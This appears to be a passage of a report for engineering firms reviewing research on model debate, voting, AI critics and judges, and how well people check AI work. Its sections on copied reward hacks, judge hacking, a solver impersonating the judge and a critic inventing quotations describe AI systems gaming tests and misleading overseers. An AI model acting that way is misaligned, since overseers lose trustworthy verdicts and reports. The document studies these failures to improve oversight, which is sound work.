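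### Letting the models discuss it

Models can also try to resolve a dispute among themselves. In the usual method, each model answers alone, reads the others' answers and reasoning, and then keeps or revises its own. After a few rounds, the majority answer wins. Researchers often call this "multi-agent debate". It differs from debate before a separate judge because the models are trying to reach an answer together, and no model has to defend a particular side.

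Du and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and reported that it made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more accurate on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies than a single model. Later researchers asked how much of the gain came from the discussion and how much from having several answers to vote on.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared voting with discussion using five copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The model's average score across seven tests was 72.1% alone, 73.8% with the best form of discussion and 76.9% with a simple vote. They also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose each model gives the right answer 60% of the time and treats every answer it reads as one more piece of evidence. On average, 60% of the answers it reads will be right, so its average confidence in the right answer will stay at 60%. Individual models may become more or less confident,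 but discussion does not tend to move them towards the right answer. This would change if models recognised good arguments and gave them more weight, as supporters of discussion hope they will.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran a larger comparison with 23 small open models. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, producing nine answers in total. For a fair comparison, the same model also answered nine times independently and took a vote:

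| Test | One answer | Discussion | Vote of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Discussion was clearly better than a single answer but no better than voting, and it used 3.4 times as many tokens because the models repeatedly reread each other's work. Nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. Discussion corrected some mistakes, and teams of different models overturned 64% of the wrong majorities they started with, but these teams still scored about one percentage point lower than a vote among the same models.

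Better designs may improve on voting. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) describes a method that gives the models a memory of earlier cases and weights their answers by confidence. For all three models tested, it was more accurate on average than voting with the same number of model calls.

### Drifting towards a wrong answer

Discussion can also turn right answers into wrong ones. In Wynn, Satija and Hadfield's *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), one team of small models scored 40% on exam questions by voting on their first answers and 28% after discussing them. Discussion hardly changed the score of a team of three copies of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model.

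Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, explains why it is hard to keep only the good revisions. A revision does harm exactly when the original answer was right, so blocking harmful revisions requires knowing which original answers were right. The models Hu tested could partly tell, but not well enough. In one set of tests, groups that began with mostly right answers ended with the right consensus at least 71% of the time, but groups that began with mostly wrong answers did so at most 32% of the time. Increasing the group from 6 models to 24 didn't help, nor did mixing different models. Hu concludes that the group needs new information before it revises, such as retrieved evidence or the result from an external verifier.

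A correct minority can rescue the group only if it speaks up. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, asked each model for its answer twice, once for the group to see and once in a separate query that said nobody would see it. This let them estimate three rates:

- ***c***, how often a model that privately disagrees with the majority gives the majority's answer in public
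- ***a***, how often a model that does this also switches to the majority's answer in private
- ***γ***, how much more often a model that sees dissent changes from wrong to right than from right to wrong

In their mathematical model, where *c* is how often models hide their disagreement, a small correct minority grows through open dissent at a rate of (1 − *c*)*γ* and shrinks through conformity at a rate of *ca*, so it can win only if *c* is below *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). If *γ* is 0.2 and *a* is 0.3, for example, the group can recover only if models hide their disagreement less than 40% of the time. In the experiments, telling models to answer honestly made them hide it less often, and groups gained more from discussion. Models that reason before answering also hid their disagreement less often, but when they did hide it, they adopted the majority's answer more readily, so reasoning did not protect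 the group.

Larger models seem to resist this pressure better. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models faced seven peers who all gave the same wrong answer. The smallest models went along with it 28% of the time, and the largest 7%.

Some recent models may rarely change their answers during a discussion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups that included GPT-5.6 models discuss political and social questions. The models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies when told to be friendly, compared with 9% to 19% when told to be hostile. Yet in more than 90% of cases, a model's final choice was the same as its first. These questions have no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models should have changed their choices, but it does show that polite agreement in a transcript is poor evidence that a dispute has been resolved.

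Discussion can also waste the knowledge of the one model that has the answer. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), teams performed 6.3% to 41.1% worse than their best member, even when told which member that was, because they tended to compromise instead of deferring to it.

### When models copy accepted work

Models can influence each other without discussing anything. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. Only 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked "accepted".

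Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected work still cheated. They could see a working method in the record, even though it was marked as unacceptable. In networks of 256 agents, where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

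Seeing another agent's work can make an agent much less independent. If two agents each cheat on 7% of tasks and never see each other's work, both will cheat on about 0.5% of tasks. If the second agent sees that the first one's cheat was accepted and copies it 94% of the time, the figure rises to about 6.6%, and anyone comparing their work on those tasks would find that they agreed.

Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a cheat that the researcher had planted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat. The agents were also doing the work, not checking it, so the results don't show how often a checker would copy another checker's verdict. But a firm can easily guard against copying by having each checker record its verdict before it sees anyone else's, and by keeping an "accepted" label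 off the work until every check is complete.

### What a disagreement is good for

Disagreement is more useful for finding errors than for correcting them. In Kohli's main test, the panel gave about 280 wrong answers, and at least one model had dissented on about 250 of them. Someone who reviewed only the disputed items would have seen about 90% of the errors. But the models disagreed on 68% of the items, so this would have saved less than a third of the work. Two accurate checkers would disagree far less often.

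*Evaluation of Small Language Models for Arabic Language Processing* (2026) used disagreement among judges to flag answers for closer inspection, without changing their scores. The judges tended to disagree over answers that were partly correct, incomplete, or fluent but inaccurate. An average score or a majority verdict would have hidden those problems.

A disagreement can also expose a gap in the marking rules. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared an AI judge's verdicts with verdicts made by hand on 30 parts of answers. They differed on two, and in both cases the model being marked had answered the question but added an extra claim, a situation the rules didn't cover. The paper added a category for such answers and repeated the comparison on new examples. Of the 12 disagreements this time, five were mistakes in the hand marking, three were clear misses by the judge, and four were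 borderline cases that led to more precise rules. Using a third model just to break the ties might have left the gap in the rules and the hand-marking mistakes unnoticed.

This suggests that it is more useful to ask the third model to find the first point where the two answers diverge, and to identify what information would decide between them, than to ask it which answer is right. For the 8 m beam, if the third model reports that the two answers make conflicting assumptions about the supports, the engineer can check which assumption is correct. An answer of "80 kNm" would only add another vote for one of them.

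## Whether debate and critique help judges in experiments

In theory, debate lets a judge decide correctly about work the judge could not have done. Researchers test this by giving judges questions with known answers and comparing their verdicts with and without an opposing side. Debate has helped most when the opposing side knew something the judge didn't and the judge could check it. Training experiments have also shown that models can learn to persuade a judge without being right.

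### Stories the judge hadn't read

Many of the early experiments used questions about short stories. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the set-up. Two debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge hasn't read the story and has to rely on their arguments and on certified quotations from the text.

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer unopposed. The adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would be right half the time. Consultancy stands in for ordinary training, where a person rates a model's answer without hearing from an opponent.

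Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when people did the arguing, and Khan and colleagues (2024) found the same with AI debaters. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the story under debate. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave judges the whole problem in maths, coding and logic, and found smaller and less consistent gains. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the early success may have come from debaters finding the right passage rather than from better checking by the judge.

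An engineer reviewing a calculation can usually see all of it, and the hard part is finding the errors. Experiments in which the judge can see all the material are therefore more relevant to this kind of review than those in which some of it is withheld.

### A critic who knows more than the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps when the judge can see everything. A strong model solves a problem, and the same model, acting as critic, gives its reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the solution. A weaker model then decides whether the solution is right. In the consultancy version, there is no critic, and the solver argues for its solution. Neither the solver nor the critic has to defend an answer it would otherwise reject, so the comparison is fairer than in the story experiments.

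The problems were programming tasks and visual logic puzzles. Debate beat consultancy on three of the five pairings of strong and weak models. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added maths problems and reported gains on five of eight pairings. The scores below average two F1 figures, one for recognising right solutions and one for recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything:

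| Task | Solver and critic / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 71.9% | 76.6% | 89.6% | 90.6% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 61.5% | 76.1% | 77.3% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1% | 69.2% | 84.6% | 83.3% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 78.9% | 77.7% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
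| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9% | 74.1% | 75.2% | 73.9% |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 64.1% | 53.5% | 70.9% | 69.0% |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 75.0% | 68.2% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5% | 54.1% | 62.5% | 57.5% |

Consultancy was easy to beat in maths because judges did 7 to 11 points worse when the solver argued for its solution than when they saw only the solution. Compared with seeing only the solution, full debate helped judges a lot in both logic pairings and one code pairing, and by about 5 points in one maths pairing. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate, in which both sides also answered each other.

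In the three pairings that improved in the original experiment, the critic mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong solutions. False acceptances fell by 7 to 10 points, while false rejections hardly changed. On a programming task, for example, the critic might supply an input that breaks the code, which the judge can then trace through the program.

Elasky and colleagues think debate helped only when two conditions held: the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. In the two code pairings that showed no gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with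 one. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions held or failed together in all of them.

Even the judges that did check may not have added much. In the successful pairings, their scores were within 3 points of the critic's. The judges also did much worse when the critic was wrong, though this may be partly because critics tend to be wrong on harder problems. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge was often rubber-stamping the verdict of a stronger critic. If so, a firm could get most of the benefit by asking the critic directly, and the judge would offer little protection against a mistaken or dishonest critic.

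A reader of the update objected that the scoring favours judges who accept and reject in balanced proportions. If half the solutions are right, a judge that accepts 50% of all solutions at random scores 50%, while one that accepts 90% at random scores about 40%, although neither can tell right solutions from wrong ones. Elasky and colleagues replied with figures for plain accuracy. Compared with consultancy, debate raised accuracy by about 11 points in both logic pairings and about 8 in the successful code pairing, but by only 2.5 and 5 points in the two successful maths pairings.

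### People judging unfamiliar subjects

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on subjects they were unlikely to know well. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and the 3D printing of organs. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one is that it funded exploratory research into them and then changed its priorities.

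Participants recruited online chose the statement they believed, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, a single copy argued for one statement, and the participant could question it.

Carro and colleagues also asked what people believed about the wider subject, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They balanced each condition so that about half the participants started with the true belief and half with the false one. Otherwise, debate could have looked effective simply because its judges already knew more. Balancing also let them count how often a debate led someone to abandon a correct belief or correct a mistaken one.

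Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Under consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce, although people became more confident. The study collected 507 decisions across five conditions, so each group was fairly small. The debate percentages fit a group of 92 in which right answers rose from 38 to 53, and the consultancy percentages fit a group of 80 in which they fell from 41 to 39.

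The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but the group started unusually low and finished only a little above the 50% expected from guessing. With groups of that size, chance could explain the 9-point gap between the two final scores. The result is encouraging for debate as a way to correct people's beliefs, but a checker who is right 58% of the time is far too unreliable to approve a design.

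Combining several people's verdicts after a debate helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, and giving more weight to confident votes brought the final accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate before deciding added nothing, which fits the results for discussion among models. Of the verdicts people gave after reading a debate and before any discussion, 61% were right overall, and 74% were right when the person's stated confidence was at least 75 out of 100.

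The AI judges' results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop may be due to chance. The small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models could already recall many of the facts, so debate gave them little new information.

The researchers also told models to hold a true or a false belief about the subject, to imitate the balance of beliefs among the human judges. Among judges given a false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% after debate, but Sonnet 4 fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers instructed the judges to respond from the assigned point of view and also to revise it for good reasons, so the scores may partly measure how each model handles conflicting instructions.

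### Winning by style

Both debaters in that experiment argued normally. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses rhetorical tricks. They used models to generate 68 debates about four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In 64 of the debates, one side padded its speeches, used impressive jargon, argued with logical fallacies, or created an early impression meant to influence how everything after it was received. The side using the trick was right in some debates and wrong in others.

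Each of 369 people judged one debate. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The study had too few judges to tell which tricks worked best. The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick changed at least one AI judge's verdict. This selection makes the figure less informative about ordinary debates but more informative about training, which also selects for whatever persuades a judge.

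Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side using a trick. Those who did chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants who explained their verdict mainly by the physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave an explanation. Those who relied on the evidence may just have been better judges, so this doesn't prove that telling people to concentrate on it would help.

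Liu and colleagues also report that judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was the same in every debate about a given story, so the 63% comes from two mystery stories and the 41% from two others. The first two may have been easier.

### Learning to please the judge

Training a model on a judge's approval also reinforces the errors that the judge tends to miss. In judge hacking, a model learns to exploit those errors instead of being right.

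In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, which involved no debate, Zhou (2026) had small models answer school maths problems without showing any reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. The models then judged their own answers without an answer key and trained on the verdicts. Training raised the share of answers that the judge approved from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at about 20%.

The gap between approval and accuracy has a simple limit. If a share *a* of the answers is right, and the judge accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones and rejects a share *r* of the right ones, then

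approval rate − accuracy = (1 − *a*)*f* − *ar*

The gap can therefore never exceed 1 − *a*, the share of answers that are wrong. Judge hacking can produce the largest gap on hard problems, where a model makes many mistakes. When Zhou let a model reason normally, the model started at 84% accuracy and the gap reached only 9 points.

The new errors also fooled judges not used in the training. Zhou tested a panel of models from three families that accepted an answer only if all three approved. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards.

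Zhou found that the judge accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging. When it was told to recompute the answer as part of its check, it still accepted 71.9%. However, the judge could solve about 93% of these problems by itself. The method therefore suits problems within the judge's ability, whereas researchers want debate for problems beyond it.

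### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic could prevent judge hacking during training. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a model acts as the judge. The team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.

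In each debate, one copy of the trained model, Alice, wrote a solution and another copy, Bob, criticised it. The judge then gave eight separate verdicts on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six favoured Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress.

Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone and at 74.7% with Bob's critiques. It reached 77.3% when the researchers trained Alice directly on the true answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and training on the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

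The gain of two percentage points is modest, and Bob's effect after the peak matters more. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell while the judge's approval kept rising, whereas with Bob, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. On real tasks with no answer key, nobody can see when accuracy has peaked, so a method is much safer to use if its accuracy doesn't decline afterward.

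Without Bob, Alice used crude tricks. About 30% of the way through training, roughly 90% of its solutions contained commentary impersonating the judge or the critic. Alice also skipped steps, adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Adding a critic created another way to hack the judge. In early trials without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and won nearly every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Alice's accuracy collapsed in these trials, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's shorter account for a general audience, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team fixed the problem by penalising critiques over a limit of between 50 and 150 words, though this may not leave Bob enough room to explain a subtle error. Kenton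 and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

They then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob began inventing quotations and falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often accepted these claims. Letting Alice reply made the judge more reliable and raised Alice's accuracy. Rebuttals had not helped in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, where the critic was free to agree with a good solution. They may be worth adding only when the critic has an incentive to mislead.

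### When the critic cheats

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) gave a less reassuring result. Kenton and colleagues report that the solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and this hacking got worse. They point out that the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems before training, and that its reasoning length was limited. Kenton and colleagues' model still had much to learn about both solving and criticising.

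Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob, the critic, may lie during training. They compare Bob to an attorney who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty. Developers keep only Alice's ability to produce a first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so they can tolerate a dishonest Bob as long as Alice learns to answer correctly. Bob pointed out real mistakes, but Brown-Cohen and Kenton were unhappy that it also wrote in bold and capitals and insisted that Alice's solution had a catastrophic flaw.

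Training of this kind can improve the solver while making the critic less useful to an engineer, who would have to sort its real objections from its bluffs. A critic for everyday checking needs some reward for raising no objections when the work is right. Kenton and colleagues tried something close to this by rewarding Bob for convincing the judge of the true verdict. Bob improved only slowly, although a separate test showed that it had learned to classify solutions accurately, so persuading a weak judge of the right verdict was harder than knowing it.

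Researchers also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment approximated training by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with a weak judge. On programming problems, selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic reversed this, and selecting the most effective critiques had no clear further benefit. But in preliminary tests, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn alongside Alice gave results no better than the judge alone. Arcadia Alignment's main experiment used only 28 questions, and selecting from existing answers can't produce the new tricks that longer training might.

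*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already reported success in training debaters with the hidden-story questions, after an earlier attempt had shown no significant improvement. The newer experiments are more informative about checking real work because the models write their own solutions instead of defending assigned answers.

### As the gap widens

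The gap in ability between judge and debater varied widely in these experiments. In Elasky and colleagues' logic puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 12.5% of the problems alone, while Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5%. On the programming tasks, Qwen3.5-35B could solve 65.2% and Qwen3.5-122B could solve 73.7%. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens as the gap grows. They measured capability on an Elo scale, as used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage normally scores about ten points out of eleven.

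"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" fits curves to results from four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger opponent. It uses the curves to estimate how often oversight would succeed in stages, where each trusted model checks a stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. At a gap of 400 Elo points, the estimated success rate is 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% for a war game. The rates are lower still for stronger systems.

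Debate did much better than the other games, but an overseer that fails about half the time can't be the last safeguard. The percentages depend on the games and on how well the curves hold beyond the data, so the downward trend is better supported than any single figure.

A small gap between critic and judge can also be a problem, since a critic with no more knowledge than the judge has little to add. Carro and colleagues note the same pattern in the 2024 experiments on fully visible problems, where debate sometimes lowered accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate may work best when the gap is moderate, but nobody has yet shown how large it should be for engineering work.

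### From test questions to a calculation

In these experiments someone already knew the answer, and the judge only had to choose between two options or accept or reject a solution. Engineering disputes are often less clear-cut, and with the 8 m beam the right verdict may be that neither answer is justified yet. Training that always requires a definite answer could discourage that verdict. Alice learned to call problems flawed as a way to get wrong answers approved, but that response would be the most useful one a model could give an engineer with an incomplete description.

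The judges were also mostly weaker models or members of the public. An engineer can check an objection better than either, by looking up a clause or working through a load case. But an engineer who already judges calculations well has less to gain from a critic. The critic may then help more by going through every page than through its knowledge.

For a firm trying this, the evidence favours one short critique from a capable model over a long exchange. Each objection should give a page, clause or number that the engineer can check, because people can be swayed by style and often don't notice. Borrowing Zhou's remedy would also be sensible, although Zhou tested it only on models. Before reading the critique, the engineer could sketch the supports and write down a rough bending moment, then see whether its objections change either one.

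## How well people check the work of AI

Most research on how often people notice AI's errors comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a doctor's reading of a scan with the true diagnosis. Some evidence also comes from programming and law, but most of the research applies only indirectly to structural engineers.

### Following a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. People may act on wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, both have happened with older automation, such as in aviation, and there is also evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted medical diagnosis.

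The clearest measurement comes from Dratsch and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Sánchez (2026) describes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. They believed that the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong:

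| Radiologist's experience | Scored correctly when the suggestion was right | Scored correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap reflects both the help from correct suggestions and the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those from systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment therefore shows that even experts can follow bad advice, but it does not show how often they do so at work.

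Experience gave more protection in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings both with and without AI.

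Automation bias may also be weaker in people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work.

The problem also arises with advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. An engineer who reads a colleague's calculation before forming an opinion runs a similar risk.

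### Missing what the AI missed

In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The group was small and the cases included unusually many AI errors, but the result suggests people search less carefully where a system has flagged nothing.

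The case for pairing a person with an AI usually assumes that they miss different things. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80% of hazards and an AI that catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses only 8%. But suppose the person becomes less careful when the AI flags nothing, and catches only 45% of the hazards the AI misses. The pair then misses 22%, more than the 20% the person would miss alone.

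### Programmers and lawyers

Perry and colleagues (2023) had some programmers work with an AI assistant and others without one. In one task, 36% of those with the assistant wrote code that would let an attacker tamper with a database, compared with 7% of the others, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026). The assistant is long out of date, so the 36% is weak evidence about current tools. A more lasting concern is that programmers with the assistant were more likely to believe their code was secure, a finding that *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) also mentions.

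Better displays may not fix misplaced confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check the work of AI agents. With the usual list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

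In law, many people don't make even simple checks, though looking up a case is usually enough to expose a fabricated one. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, and the number has grown each year despite court sanctions. The count includes filings by people without lawyers, and it may be rising because more people use AI, so it doesn't show that individual lawyers have become less careful.

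Looking up every citation would not reveal a relevant case that the AI had left out. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find such an omission is to redo the research. An engineer checking a calculation has the same difficulty with a missing load case, since every line on the page may be right.

People also decide how much checking a job deserves. AI users interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or they trusted the system. Checking less can be sensible, but some users realised only later that they had stopped checking properly.

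A firm can make this worse by requiring checkers to correct every error they find, which gives them a reason to find fewer. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. Those who had to correct each error they flagged became less engaged and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

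*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of experiments on people working with AI, combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

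The outcome depended heavily on which of the two was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
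| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse than the AI overrule it at the wrong times. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few can have involved anything like a current LLM, and their results varied widely. But if this explanation is right, better models will make human overrides less useful on any task where the person has no special knowledge.

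Something like this may have happened in a trial that gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not establish why the physicians gained so little, and the confidence interval includes a modest benefit.

Results from mammography are more encouraging. In a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screenings were no more common. Sánchez suggests that AI helps here because a radiologist can check a flag quickly by looking at the marked area. Checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested that explanation directly, but it is consistent with the argument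 for short, specific critiques of engineering work.

### When errors become rare

In March 2026, the American Society of Civil Engineers reported an argument by Dan Reynolds, who leads AI work at the engineering firm Walter P Moore. Reynolds argues that even if models are eventually right 98% of the time, letting them control a design would be no more comfortable, because the other 2% would be "that much harder to identify and correct."

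Research on vigilance supports part of this. People watching for a signal detect it less reliably as it becomes rarer and the watch gets longer, as *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes. But a fall in the detection rate doesn't necessarily leave more errors in the work. Suppose a reviewer reads 1,000 calculations:

| Model is right | Wrong calculations | Reviewer catches | Errors left | Calculations read per error found |
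|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 200 | 70% | 60 | about 7 |
| 98% of the time | 20 | 70% | 6 | about 71 |
| 98% of the time | 20 | 20% | 16 | 250 |

Even if the reviewer's detection rate falls to 20%, far fewer errors remain than before. Without a reviewer, there would be 20. Reynolds is therefore right that the human check becomes weaker, but a better model is still somewhat reassuring unless its remaining errors are much more serious. The more practical problem is that a firm would be paying someone to read 250 calculations for each error found, and could easily believe that this person was its main protection.

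Rare errors also give people fewer reminders to check. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Careful students may notice more fabrications, so the survey can't show whether coming across them led students to check more.

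### Losing the skill

A person who relies on AI may also become worse at working without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Among colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after. Different patients or seasonal changes could explain some of the fall.

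A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

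Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be little help to an engineering firm that uses AI every day and needs its engineers to notice its mistakes.

The inexperienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, but there was no clear sign that they learned from using it. Once the AI was removed, they did no better than before, after the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. However, three of the seven doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting gain.

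Graduate engineers might likewise produce better calculations with AI but learn less about how to do them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which people who got fluent AI help felt they understood a great deal when they had learned the least. A polyp-detection rate doesn't predict how AI will affect structural engineers, but a firm could measure the effect by having its graduates do some calculations without AI and comparing the results from year to year.

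### Asking authors to show that they understand

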